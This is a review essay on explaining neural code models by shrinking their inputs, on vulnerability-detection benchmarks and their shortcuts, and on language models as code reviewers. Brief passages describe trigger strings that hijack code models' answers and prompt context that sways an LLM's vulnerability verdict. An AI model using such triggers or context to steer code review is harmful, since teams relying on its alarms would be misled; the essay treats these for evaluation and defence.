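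Delta debugging works best if adding code to a fragment that is sufficient for a prediction never changes that prediction, but neural networks don't always behave this way. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021), the main critique of SIVAND, describes a method that a model had correctly named `addItem`. Delta debugging stopped at `size(); return; mItems.add(position);` because deleting any one of the five names and keywords changed the prediction, even though the shorter fragment `mItems.add();` was enough for the model to predict `addItem`.

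### A method called `onCreate`

One of the methods that Rabin and colleagues gave to the naming model Code2Vec sets up a screen in an Android app:

```java
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState) {
    super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
    setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
}
```

Code2Vec gives the correct name, `onCreate`, a score of 1.0. A developer could explain this answer in several ways. The call to `super.onCreate` suggests that the method overrides one of the same name in its parent class, and `setContentView` is typical of Android screens. Rabin and colleagues let SIVAND delete single characters, and the score changed as follows:

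| Step | What remained of the body | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both calls, complete | 1.0 |
| 7 | `super.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s);` | 1.0 |
| 10 | `s.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s);` | 0.99 |
| 13 | `s.onCreate(snte); View(s);` | 0.98 |
| 15 | `s.onCreate(snte);(s);` | 0.62 |
| 18 | `s.onCreate(snte);;` | 0.46 |
| 27 | `s.onCreate(e);` | 0.86 |
| 29 | `s.onCreate();` | 0.79 |

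Cutting `super` down to `s` removed the evidence of inheritance but hardly lowered the score. A call with the same name as the method was enough for the model to answer correctly.

The big drop at step 15 is harder to interpret. It came when `View` disappeared, so losing the last trace of Android may have lowered the score, or the odd remnant `(s);` may have done so. The score later recovered to 0.86 without any Android cue, which favours the second explanation, and Rabin and colleagues also suspect that the code's irregularity lowered the score. Either way, the score reflects both how much evidence is left and how strange the code has become.

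Whether the call is a shortcut depends on how the model treats similar methods. A method that overrides `onCreate` normally calls the parent's version, so the call is good evidence for the name. But a method that calls `onCreate` on some other object probably needs a different name. One could replace `super` with another object in the intact method and check whether Code2Vec still predicts `onCreate`. The reduction suggests that it probably would, but doesn't test this.

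### Four models, two tasks

Rabin and colleagues tested two models that name methods, Code2Vec and Code2Seq. Both represent a method as a collection of paths through its syntax tree, each connecting two tokens. Code2Vec combines the paths into one vector and picks a name from a large vocabulary, while Code2Seq builds the name from parts. Both were trained on Java code from 9,000 GitHub projects.

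The other two models look for variable misuse in Python, a bug in which a programmer has used the wrong variable in one place, often after copying and pasting. Given a function, they point to the wrong variable and to a token that contains the right one, or report that there is no bug. One is a recurrent network, which reads the tokens in sequence, and the other is a six-layer transformer. The bugs in their training data were synthetic.

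For naming, Rabin and colleagues drew 1,000 test methods that the models had named correctly. For variable misuse, they drew 2,000 functions that both models had judged correctly, half of them with a bug. The averages for deletion of whole tokens were:

| Model | Tokens before | Share removed | Overlap with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | 76 | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| Code2Seq | 76 | 61.2% | 72.6% |
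| Recurrent network | 82 | 93.6% | No attention |
| Transformer | 82 | 89.4% | 85.9% |

The percentages for the two tasks are not comparable. In variable misuse, SIVAND had to keep every occurrence of a variable, since any of them could be part of the answer, and the percentages count only the tokens it was allowed to delete. Rabin and colleagues later write that the models tolerate the removal of as much as 90 percent of tokens, but their plots show reductions of between 50 and 80 percent when measured against the length of the whole program.

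For some functions in the variable-misuse task, SIVAND deleted everything it was allowed to delete, and the model still gave the correct answer from little more than a list of variable names in their original order. In one buggy function, the programmer passed `mtime` to a call that needed `name`, before `mtime` had a value. The recurrent network's minimal version kept the faulty call, while the transformer's kept the later assignment to `mtime`. A programmer might mention either the call or the assignment when explaining the bug.

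SIVAND could shrink programs about as much when the prediction was wrong as when it was correct. Across all models, it removed 62.9 percent of the input for correct predictions and 64.8 percent for wrong ones. The averages in the table would give about 77 percent for the correct ones, so these two figures presumably count all tokens. A developer therefore can't use the size of the minimal program to tell whether a prediction is likely to be wrong.

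Rabin and colleagues compared the surviving tokens with an equal number of tokens that received the most attention. The overlap was 64 percent in Code2Vec and 86 percent in the transformer, but chance alone would produce a good part of it. About 38 percent of the tokens survive in Code2Vec, so a random selection of the same size would overlap by roughly 38 percent. In the transformer, the surviving tokens include all the variables that SIVAND was not allowed to change, so the 86 percent may largely reflect the model's attention to variables. Rabin and colleagues present the overlap as large, but elsewhere they say that Code2Vec's attention correlates only poorly with the essential tokens.

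### The objection from unnatural inputs

Code2Vec was trained on complete methods. `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` resembles none of them, so training did not prepare the model to handle such a fragment sensibly. The model still has to predict a name, and `onCreate` is the only informative word left. On the full method, it could have reached the same prediction from several cues together. The experiment therefore shows that the fragment is enough to produce the prediction, but not which cues the model used on the original method.

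Researchers studying ordinary language had found this problem earlier. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) shortened questions that a model answered from a given passage. They reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model still gave the same correct answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. The word "did" is not a sensible explanation for the model's answer to the original question.

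Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to be uncertain about shortened questions. The average minimal question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, while accuracy on normal questions barely changed, from 77.4 to 78.0. How far an input shrinks therefore depends partly on how the model was trained to respond to fragments, and a developer can change that with little effect on accuracy.

Rabin and colleagues anticipated some of this. They write that SIVAND doesn't try to preserve a program's meaning or validity, and they treat it as a finding that losing these has little effect on the models' predictions. They think the models have learned real patterns, such as that a variable shouldn't appear before its assignment, but that their predictions depend little on whether the whole function is complete and well formed.

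This reply answers a different objection well. It shows that the models stay confident on badly broken code, which matters for a tool that uses confidence to determine when to withhold a prediction, but it doesn't show what determines the prediction on intact code. Rabin and colleagues are careful about `onCreate`, saying that even if the model detected the Android features, it did not need them. Later they say that models use simple patterns "quite literally to the exclusion of almost all else", which the reductions do not show.

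Training a model on the fragments would better test whether the result is just a quirk of how models react to unfamiliar input. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found image classifiers that stayed confident with 95 percent of an image masked. They also showed that pixels at the borders of photographs are enough both to train a classifier and to test one. Those pixels must carry real information about the labels, so unfamiliar input can't be the whole explanation. Rabin and colleagues did not run the equivalent test, which would have been to train a naming model on shrunken methods.

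### More than one minimal program

A single minimal program can mislead even about what is sufficient for a prediction. Code2Vec correctly named another method `main`. When Rabin and colleagues deleted whole branches of the syntax tree, `void f(String args) {}` remained, which suggests that the method's parameter was the cue. When they deleted characters instead, the result kept a call to `Main` in the body but lost the name `args`. Either fragment is enough for the model to predict `main`, so a tool that showed a developer only one would give a partial explanation that appears complete.

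*Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, a 2022 follow-up to SIVAND, reports that delta debugging sometimes got stuck when several subsets preserved the prediction, and needed a timer to move it on. The search also wastes time on code that doesn't parse. Only about 37 of the roughly 350 candidates that SIVAND tried per method for the naming models were valid Java. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) switched to Perses, a reducer that uses the grammar to decide what to delete. Perses removed 20 percent more tokens on average and took about 8 minutes instead of 17 on large programs. This makes the method more practical but doesn't answer the objection that the reduced programs are unnatural inputs.

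Some cues can't show up in a minimal program. Rabin and colleagues give the number of lines as an example. A model that relied on length, like the rule in RXSynth that picks the shorter version of a method, would change its answer as the code shrank, and the remaining tokens wouldn't show why.

### Requiring that the cue also be necessary

Wang and colleagues tried to fix the method by adding a second condition. The model must still make the same prediction when given only the fragment, and deleting the fragment from the original program must also change the prediction. They call the smallest such fragment the "wheat" and the rest the "chaff".

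The last line of their `addItem` method, `log("Add item;");`, is enough on its own for the model to predict `addItem`, but deleting it from the full method leaves the model's five highest probabilities almost unchanged. `mItems.add();` is also enough on its own, and deleting it does change those probabilities. Wang and colleagues report that deleting the features SIVAND finds almost never changes the original prediction, though they give no figure. If that is right, it is the strongest evidence against reading SIVAND's output as the reason for a prediction.

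It would not prove that the model ignored those features, because if either of two cues is enough for the prediction, deleting one leaves the prediction unchanged. The two conditions together handle this case fairly well, because only a fragment with both cues would pass.

They also retrained the models so that the unnatural inputs would resemble training data. They generated small fragments, had 458 students and 84 developers check whether the labels fitted, and added about 1.76 million fragments to the training data of four datasets. Accuracy rose very slightly. After retraining, WheaCha found exactly the same wheat as before in 92 to 97 percent of programs, whereas SIVAND's result stayed the same in only 38 to 46 percent and was entirely different in 21 to 35 percent.

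This shows that SIVAND's explanations are unstable, but unfamiliar input is only one possible cause. If there are several minimal programs, a tiny change in the model could lead the search to a different one. The comparison also favours WheaCha, since its procedure produced the fragments, and training on them may have reinforced the cues it looks for.

The stricter test nevertheless supports much of what Rabin and colleagues suspected. Across four models, the wheat averaged 6 to 10 tokens. When CodeBERT wrote documentation, the wheat averaged 6.8 tokens, and in 49 percent of programs it consisted of bare identifiers. Two of the models received extra information about data flow and similar properties, but this was part of the wheat in less than 3 percent of programs. So short, local cues seem to determine many predictions in these older models, even though SIVAND often identifies the wrong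 ones.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether high attention marks the wheat. In Code2Vec, the tenth of the input with the highest attention contained all of the wheat in 52.5 percent of programs, compared with 4.4 percent for SHAP. In CodeBERT, the figures were 42 and 6 percent. Attention did much better than its reputation would suggest, but in CodeBERT it still missed part of the wheat in more than half of the programs.

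### From explaining models to saving computation

If models need so little of a program, a team could delete the rest to save money. The cost of attention grows with the square of the input length, so shorter programs are much cheaper to process. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Diet Code Is Healthy*, built DietCode for this purpose. They averaged CodeBERT's attention weights over all layers and heads on a large collection of code, and found that keywords such as `public` and statements such as method signatures get the most. DietCode then keeps the statements with the most total attention that fit within a chosen length. (Two simpler versions drop tokens at random or by frequency.)

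In code search and code summarisation, DietCode performed comparably to the full model with about 40 percent less computation. The model was fine-tuned and tested on pruned programs, so the objection about unnatural inputs largely doesn't apply. The results show that a model can learn these tasks from pruned code, but they don't show which tokens an ordinary CodeBERT uses when it has the whole program.

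Other work returns to the original purpose of delta debugging, which is to shorten inputs that make a program fail. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) has a language model write a program that shortens a failing test input, then gives the shorter input to the model that repairs the bug. The shorter input only has to help with the repair, so it doesn't need to explain a model's prediction.

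### Shrinking prompts, and adding cues instead

Alipour, one of SIVAND's creators, has since applied the method to language models. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened the worked examples in a prompt that asks a model to turn requests for Python functions into logical formulas. They tested six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and kept a deletion only if the model still gave the right formulas for two test cases, both at first and on a second run. On average, they could delete 65.3 percent of the characters, with individual runs ranging from 38 to 87 percent.

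The researchers then gave each model the prompts shortened using the other models. With random sampling switched off, 22 of the 30 pairings produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78 percent. The prompt shortened using Qwen-2.5-32B did not work for any other model. The parts of a prompt that remain after shortening therefore depend on the model as well as the task. Similarly, different lines of the same function remained for the two variable-misuse models.

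Alfageeh and colleagues call the surviving structure "causally necessary", but their search, like SIVAND's, finds a version that suffices and doesn't test whether its parts are needed in the full prompt. The evidence is also limited to one prompt of 1,749 characters and two test cases. A large model may need few examples because it can already write logical formulas.

Adding a cue to an intact program largely avoids the problem of unnatural inputs. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for short pieces of text that push a model towards a chosen answer when inserted into many different programs. The models had been trained on clean data, so nobody had planted these triggers. The researchers tested 44 scenarios, covering tasks such as defect detection and code repair and models from CodeBERT to StarCoder and GPT-3.5. They found that such triggers were widespread,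 including in the larger models. The triggers were weaker than deliberately planted ones, and they often carried over between models fine-tuned on the same dataset. Chen and colleagues identify bias in the training data as one cause, for instance when an identifier happens to appear mostly with one label.

This is better evidence of influence than a shrunken program provides, because the rest of the code is still there and the cue overrides it. The same cue may not determine the model's ordinary predictions, since an optimiser was used to find text with an unusually strong effect. For a team that deploys such a model, the more practical result is that retraining it to unlearn a known trigger worked well, while the other defences Chen and colleagues tried did not work consistently.

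## Detecting vulnerabilities: whether the bug is what triggers the alarm

When SIVAND shrinks a method called `onCreate`, it is unclear whether the remaining fragment still fits that name. A program with a security bug is easier to judge because the bug is either still there after shrinking or gone. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, used this to measure how often a vulnerability detector that correctly flagged a program still flags it after the bug is gone. On one dataset of artificial programs, this happened with more than a third of the correctly flagged programs.

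### Signal-aware recall

The method starts with a function that the detector has correctly flagged. Delta debugging deletes tokens for as long as the detector still flags what remains. SIVAND accepted any fragment, but here each candidate also has to compile and contain either the original bug or no bug, so that the deletions can't introduce a new one. Infer, an analyser that looks for bugs without running the program, then checks whether the original bug is still in the final snippet.

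Take the version of `last_price` in which the array is called `buf`, and the invented detector that only looks for that name. It would still flag this:

```c
int last_price(int *buf) { return 1; }
```

The snippet compiles but no longer accesses the array, so the detector gets no credit for its alarm.

Now suppose a test set has 100 vulnerable functions, of which a detector flags 90 and misses 10. The bug is still in the final snippet for 60 of the 90 and gone for the other 30. Recall is 90 percent, while signal-aware recall (SAR) is

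$$\mathrm{SAR} = \frac{TP'}{TP' + FN' + FN} = \frac{60}{60 + 30 + 10} = 60\%$$

Here $TP'$ counts the flagged functions whose snippet keeps the bug, $FN'$ the flagged functions whose snippet loses it, and $FN$ the functions that the detector missed. A detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 100 percent, but its SAR would be close to 0 because the search could shrink every function to the smallest code that compiles. False alarms affect neither recall nor SAR.

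Suneja and colleagues trained a recurrent network (RNN) and two other networks typical of the time, a convolutional network (CNN) that processes the tokens as if they formed an image and a graph network (GNN) that works on a graph of the program's syntax and data flow. They used three datasets. s-bAbI consists of about 475,000 generated C functions in which the only kind of bug is a buffer overflow. Juliet is a synthetic test suite for static analysers, from which they took 118,000 functions. The third contains 6,728 real functions from GitHub projects such as OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The last column below, calculated from the other two, is the share of correct alarms for which the snippet kept the bug.

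| Dataset | Network | Recall | SAR | Bug kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | CNN | 95.4% | 58.4% | 61% |
| s-bAbI | RNN | 95.9% | 59.6% | 62% |
| s-bAbI | GNN | 99.7% | 62.7% | 63% |
| Juliet | CNN | 99.9% | 77.0% | 77% |
| Juliet | RNN | 98.6% | 76.0% | 77% |
| Juliet | GNN | 99.9% | 76.8% | 77% |
| GitHub | CNN | 54.9% | 46.2% | 84% |
| GitHub | RNN | 61.8% | 52.4% | 85% |
| GitHub | GNN | 69.8% | 60.8% | 87% |

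The paper's abstract describes a fall from the high 90s to below 60, but that holds only for the CNN and the RNN on s-bAbI. The gap is much smaller on real code, though the networks barely worked there, with accuracies of 57 to 60 percent.

One Juliet function copies 11 characters into a buffer that holds 10. The CNN still flagged the function as vulnerable after the search deleted the statement that does the copying. A GNN with an F1 of 99 percent correctly flagged a short program that writes past the end of an array. But when Suneja and colleagues changed the condition `if (b < a)` to `if (b)`, which leaves the overflow unchanged, the GNN classified the program as not vulnerable.

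### How much depends on the search and the checker

SAR depends on which snippet the search finds, and it is not a strict upper bound on how often a detector uses the bug. Suneja and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because the search may have missed a smaller flagged snippet without the bug. But if either the bug or the name `buf` is enough to trigger an alarm, the search may end with `buf` alone, which lowers SAR even though the bug may have contributed to the original prediction.

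The bug can also remain in the reduced code even if the detector did not rely on it. Because every candidate had to compile, the search removed only 39 to 46 percent of the code on average, and many bugs may have been in the part that stayed. About 12 to 13 percent of the flagged GitHub functions could not be reduced at all, and for the CNN this was entirely due to compilation failures. An unreduced function keeps its bug, so the formula counts it in the detector's favour. The study did not compare its results with random deletion under the same rules, which would have shown how many bugs remain by chance.

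On the two synthetic datasets, the sets of correctly flagged programs that still contained their bug after reduction overlapped by more than 90 percent across the three networks. Suneja and colleagues infer that the networks learned the same quirks of the data despite their very different architectures. This is plausible, but all three networks were also tested with the same search procedure and compiler, which partly determine what code can be removed.

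The results also depend on the checker. If Infer misses a bug that is still in the snippet, the detector gets less credit than it deserves. Where Infer disagreed with the dataset about the original function, the researchers used a more lenient check, whether the buggy line was still there. They report that using only this check still shows a lack of signal awareness, though a less pronounced one. The labels for the GitHub functions come from comparing Infer's output before and after a repair, so the labels and the checker may share mistakes. The researchers also acknowledge that a perfect checker would make the detector unnecessary.

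In a follow-up from the same group, *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) added shrunken programs to the training data, each labelled by whether it still contained the bug. Signal awareness rose by a factor of up to 4.8. Showing the networks simple programs before complex ones raised it by up to 32 percent. The larger gain is hard to interpret because the same kind of deletion produced both the extra training programs and the snippets in the test. The networks may have learned to use the bug when classifying full functions, or they may mainly have learned to classify shrunken ones.

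### Labels that reward the wrong cue

Most datasets of real vulnerabilities are built from security fixes. A script finds commits (recorded changes to a project) that fix a security bug, and labels the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable. Suppose a commit repairs `last_price` by adding a parameter for the value to return when the array is empty. Every function that calls `last_price` has to change too, so the script labels all of them vulnerable. A model trained on these labels learns to predict whether a security fix changed a function, which is only loosely related to whether the function has a bug.

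Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, compiled estimates of how often the label "vulnerable" is correct, partly by checking 50 functions per dataset themselves. The label was correct 25 percent of the time in BigVul and 24 percent in Devign, two of the most widely used datasets. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 100 functions from each and found 39 and 47 percent. The estimates differ because deciding what counts as vulnerable takes judgement, but all four are below half. Ding and colleagues also found that 12.7 percent of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set had exact copies in the training set.

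The PrimeVul dataset was built to avoid these problems. It labels a function vulnerable only if it was the only function that a security fix changed, or if the public description of the vulnerability names it (or names its file, and the fix changed no other function there). Manual checks found 86 percent of the labels correct under the first rule and 92 percent under the second. PrimeVul has no duplicates, and its test functions come from later commits than its training functions. It contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 non-vulnerable functions.

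In the study's best-known result, StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on BigVul and had an F1 of 68.26 percent on BigVul but 3.09 percent on PrimeVul. When it was fine-tuned on PrimeVul instead, its F1 on PrimeVul rose to 18.05 percent, so much of the gap remains even when the training data match the test. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, at 2.7 percent of the test set, which lowers F1 even for an equally good detector. The BigVul score was a very poor predictor of performance on PrimeVul, but the drop does not show how much of that score came from shortcuts and how much from duplicates or wrong labels.

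Even the 18 percent figure overstates the model's performance. If a team sets the threshold so that StarCoder2 flags at most 0.5 percent of non-vulnerable functions, it misses 89.64 percent of the vulnerable ones. On the PrimeVul test set, it would find 72 of 695 vulnerable functions and raise up to 126 false alarms.

Ding and colleagues also tested models on pairs of functions, a vulnerable one and its repaired version, that share at least 80 percent of their text. The model sees one version at a time.

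| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both passed | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned on PrimeVul | 2.30% | 8.16% | 88.30% | 1.24% |
| GPT-4, asked to reason step by step | 12.94% | 54.26% | 24.47% | 8.33% |
| Random guessing | 22.70% | 26.24% | 26.42% | 24.65% |

Adding up the columns shows that GPT-4 flagged 67 percent of the vulnerable versions and 63 percent of the repaired ones, so the bug made a small difference to its answers. These rates give a better idea of what GPT-4 could do than the first column, where Ding and colleagues are correct that it didn't beat random guessing. Guessing has an advantage in that column because it treats the two versions independently, while a model tends to give two nearly identical functions the same answer. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) makes a related point about paired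 benchmarks in its title. A model that flags nearly everything or nearly nothing can't get many pairs right, whatever it has learned.

Testing a model on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because the labels may be wrong. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned and tested StarCoder2 on BigVul, it labeled both functions correctly in 35.23 percent of pairs and reversed the labels in only 2.18 percent. But most of the functions that BigVul labels vulnerable are not, so the model must often have distinguished the old version from the new one by something other than a vulnerability. Copied functions are one possible explanation.

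### When the function does not contain the answer

Whether `last_price` is a security hole depends on whether any part of the program can call it with an empty array. If every caller checks the length first, the unchecked index is harmless, but you can't tell whether they do from the function alone. Risse and colleagues argue that vulnerability normally depends on context outside the function in this way. They surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading venues between 2020 and 2024, and in 88 percent of them the model had to classify a single function on its own.

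Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They judged 151 to be actually vulnerable, and needed information from outside the function to decide this in every case. This information usually concerned the function's arguments or another function it calls. For example, a TensorFlow function divides by its argument `num_splits`, which is a vulnerability only if a caller can set that argument to zero. The researchers also tried to invent a plausible program in which each of 90 functions labelled secure would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82.

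They conclude that single functions are not a sound basis for evaluating detectors. This is right if the detector has to establish that a vulnerability exists. It is less decisive for a tool that estimates risk, because an unchecked index is more worrying than a checked one even when nobody knows the callers. A reviewer would want to know about `last_price` in either case. But such estimates should often be wrong, and the best published detector for BigVul had an F1 of 0.96. A score that high is a reason to suspect shortcuts, because experts needed outside information every time and many of the dataset's labels are wrong.

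To find out whether such shortcuts exist, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how many times each word occurs in a function, with no information about word order. Training and evaluating it took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

A classifier that uses only word counts gets the same input whether a function's check comes before or after the array access, so it can't be following the logic. It still nearly matches the best models on the two most popular datasets. On DiverseVul it falls well behind the better models, so they must be using something there that it could not extract from word counts.

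Risse and colleagues concede that they have not proved that the leading models rely on such cues, but elsewhere in the paper they call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the models' good performance. The first statement is better supported, because the experiment shows only that a shortcut was available and was enough for a high score.

*PrimeVul*-style cleaning may not remove simple cues from a benchmark. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) compared language models with a classifier that uses only code metrics, which are summary measurements of a function's code. On a more demanding benchmark, the classifier had an F1 of 20.32 percent, and the best fine-tuned model, UniXcoder, had 20.69 percent. Random guessing gave about 4 percent, and general-purpose language models did worse than all the other approaches.

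### Whether the important lines are the vulnerable ones

Datasets with good labels still leave open which part of a function led to an alarm. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, compared the lines that mattered most to a detector with the lines marked as vulnerable. Their measure, Detection Alignment (DA), gives each line $l$ a relevance $r_l$ between 0 and 1, and sets $g_l$ to 1 if the line is vulnerable and to 0 otherwise:

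$$\mathrm{DA} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

Suppose a function has ten lines, one of them vulnerable. If the vulnerable line has a relevance of 1 and the others 0.2 each, DA is 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 0.36. If instead a harmless line has a relevance of 1 and the other nine, including the vulnerable one, have 0.2 each, DA falls to 0.2 / 3.6, or 0.06.

Pintore and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5 and LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT, and tested them on BigVul. They calculated relevance in four ways. Two used attention weights, one from the first layer and one from the last. A third passed the output score back through the network layer by layer. The fourth, integrated gradients, measured how strongly the output responds to each token as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real function. When trained on BigVul, LineVul had an F1 of 0.91 and CodeT5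 of 0.93, but their DA was only 0.08 to 0.12 across all four methods. The researchers conclude that non-vulnerable lines cause most of the correct alarms.

That may be true, but DA can be low for a long function even when the detector ranks the vulnerable line first. With the relevance values from the first example, a 50-line function gets a DA of 1 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or 0.09, which is within the range that Pintore and colleagues found. They give no score for a detector with random or evenly spread relevance, which readers would need to tell a bad value from an ordinary one. Models trained on Devign had a DA between 0.09 and 0.14 although their F1 on BigVul was only 0.10 to 0.13, so DA hardly separated detectors that work on BigVul from those that don't.

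The marked lines are also unreliable. They come from BigVul, where at most about 39 percent of the functions labelled vulnerable really are, and if a function has no vulnerability, relevance scores cannot align with one. The models received only the first 510 tokens of each function, so they may not have received the marked line in the 426 of 1,055 vulnerable functions that were longer. DA also counts every missed function as 0, so a low average can reflect poor detection as well as misplaced relevance.

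Their individual examples are more telling. In one, a function uses `strcpy` to copy a name of unlimited length into memory, which can cause an overflow. A CodeBERT model trained on Devign flagged the function, but much of the relevance fell on a later line that calls `memcpy`, another copying function. In Devign, `memcpy` occurs in 766 vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. Supporting this would also require knowing how often `memcpy` occurs in Devign's non-vulnerable functions. Replacing `memcpy` in the flagged function and running the model again would test this directly.

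### Training on counterfactual edits

*VISION* tries to remove shortcuts during training. The researchers took the PrimeVul functions in one category, improper input validation, of which 14,473 were sound and only 471 were vulnerable. They asked GPT-4o-mini to change each function as little as possible so that its label flipped. Discarding failed edits left 13,778 pairs. They trained a graph network on different mixtures of originals and edits, always with equal numbers of sound and vulnerable examples, and tested every version on the same held-out pairs.

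Trained only on originals, the network was 51.8 percent accurate and found 3.6 percent of the vulnerable functions. The best mixture raised accuracy to 97.8 percent, and a different mixture raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 4.5 to 95.8 percent. However, the data contain a new shortcut, because a network could score about 97 percent by learning to recognise GPT-4o-mini's edits. Nearly all the originals were sound, so nearly all the edits introduced a bug. As a result, GPT-4o-mini produced 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions (97 percent), while 97 percent of the sound functions are originals.

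Such an edit detector would label 96.9 percent of pairs correctly and reverse the labels in the other 3.1 percent, because in those the original is the vulnerable version. The table compares this hypothetical detector with the results.

| Training data | Both right | Both flagged | Both passed | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 4.50% | 0.00% | 95.43% | 0.07% |
| 60% originals, 40% edits | 93.69% | 6.31% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
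| 50% originals, 50% edits | 95.79% | 0.44% | 0.00% | 3.77% |
| Edits only | 41.51% | 57.40% | 0.65% | 0.44% |
| Edit detector (imaginary) | 96.9% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |

The network with the best pair score looks much like the edit detector. The one trained on 60 percent originals does not, since it flagged nearly every vulnerable function, including the few that people had written. The difference may arise because *VISION* repeated scarce examples to balance the mixtures. An even mixture of originals and edits is already balanced, so it may have kept the link between edits and bugs that repetition weakened in the others.

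The edits may also contain words that reveal the label. In the published example, GPT-4o-mini made a function vulnerable by adding a parameter called `user_input` and a comment identifying the flaw. The graph may omit the comment, but the parameter is part of the code. A fairer test would use only pairs in which a developer repaired a real bug, or have a language model rewrite both versions so that its style didn't reveal the label. Risse and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which training models against certain harmless rewrites only made them overfit to those rewrites, and the same could happen here.

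*VISION* also examined which parts of the code the network relied on. In one vulnerable function, the network trained on originals depended heavily on `EPERM`, a standard error code unrelated to the bug. After training on an even mixture, the unchecked array access had more influence, which is encouraging but only one example. A more general measure, the distance between the average explanations for vulnerable and sound functions, rose from 0.0006 to 0.0016 with the even mixture but fell to 0.0001 with the mixture that had the best accuracy, so the explanations don't confirm that better scores came from better evidence.

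Work on this kind of training continues. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) applies counterfactual constraints to function-level detection.

### General language models in 2026

A developer in 2026 would probably ask a general language model to look for the bug. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested several of these general models, from spring 2026, on about 150 code samples, roughly half of them vulnerable. The paper argues for specialised security models.

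| Model | Accuracy | Vulnerable samples caught | Sound samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 83.3% | 82.1% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3% | 89.7% | 27.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 91.0% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.4% | 33.3% |

With so few samples, a difference of two or three points means little, and the false alarms matter more. If 50 in 1,000 functions were vulnerable and the same rates applied, Codex 5.3 would find 41 of them and raise about 145 false alarms, so 22 percent of its warnings would be correct. That share would be higher in practice if the benchmark's non-vulnerable samples are harder to classify than ordinary code, as they may be.

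None of this shows whether the bug caused a model to flag the code. Paired tests are the closest equivalent to signal-aware recall for checking this, and they don't require access to a model's internals. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests current fine-tuned language models on vulnerable functions and their near-identical repairs. As with the Java pairs in RXSynth, the results may depend on whether a model is given both versions together or one at a time.

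Language models may also make different kinds of mistakes from the older networks. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models as security auditors, found that the models made almost no errors about the program's local structure. It concludes that they read the code correctly and then misjudge it. Such a model could detect that `last_price` has no check and still be wrong about whether the missing check matters, because judging that requires knowing the callers.

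Language models have one potential shortcut that a function classifier lacks, which is the rest of the prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) has a neat design for testing this. It keeps the code $S$ identical, places it in two different contexts $C^+$ and $C^-$, and compares how often the model $f$ answers "vulnerable" (1):

$$\Pr[f(C^+, S) = 1] - \Pr[f(C^-, S) = 1]$$

In a hypothetical example, the context might mention that a senior engineer has already approved the function. Adding this doesn't change whether the function has a bug, so the bug can't explain a systematic difference between results with and without it. Teams that use a language model for code review could easily run this test on their own prompts.

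Function-level scores are also a poor guide to how well a model can do with a whole repository, where it can look up the callers of `last_price`. Risse and colleagues recommend giving models this context, but they warn that it won't fix the old benchmarks, on which models already score well without it. They prefer that a model prove a vulnerability exists by producing a test case that exploits it. If an input to the real program makes it call `last_price` with an empty array, the alarm is justified, whatever cue led the model to look there. Requiring proof doesn't help with bugs the model misses because the usual cues are absent, so a team would still need counterfactual edits to find out how often that happens.

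## Inside a language model that classifies code as vulnerable

Paired tests can show that a bug barely affects a model's answer, but not what the model computes instead. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) looks for that computation inside Gemma-2-2b, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters. The paper concludes that the model mainly recognises safe patterns, such as bounds checks, and answers "vulnerable" when it finds none. The paper's ablations are evidence against this, and several of its measurements may only reflect the functions' length.

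### Detection by absence

If the claim is right, some part of the model responds to the line `if (count < 1) return 0;` in `last_price`. Without that line, that part would stay inactive, so the model would classify the function as vulnerable. Al Atiiq and colleagues point out that an attacker could then hide a bug behind an irrelevant check, and that sound code in an unusual style would cause false alarms.

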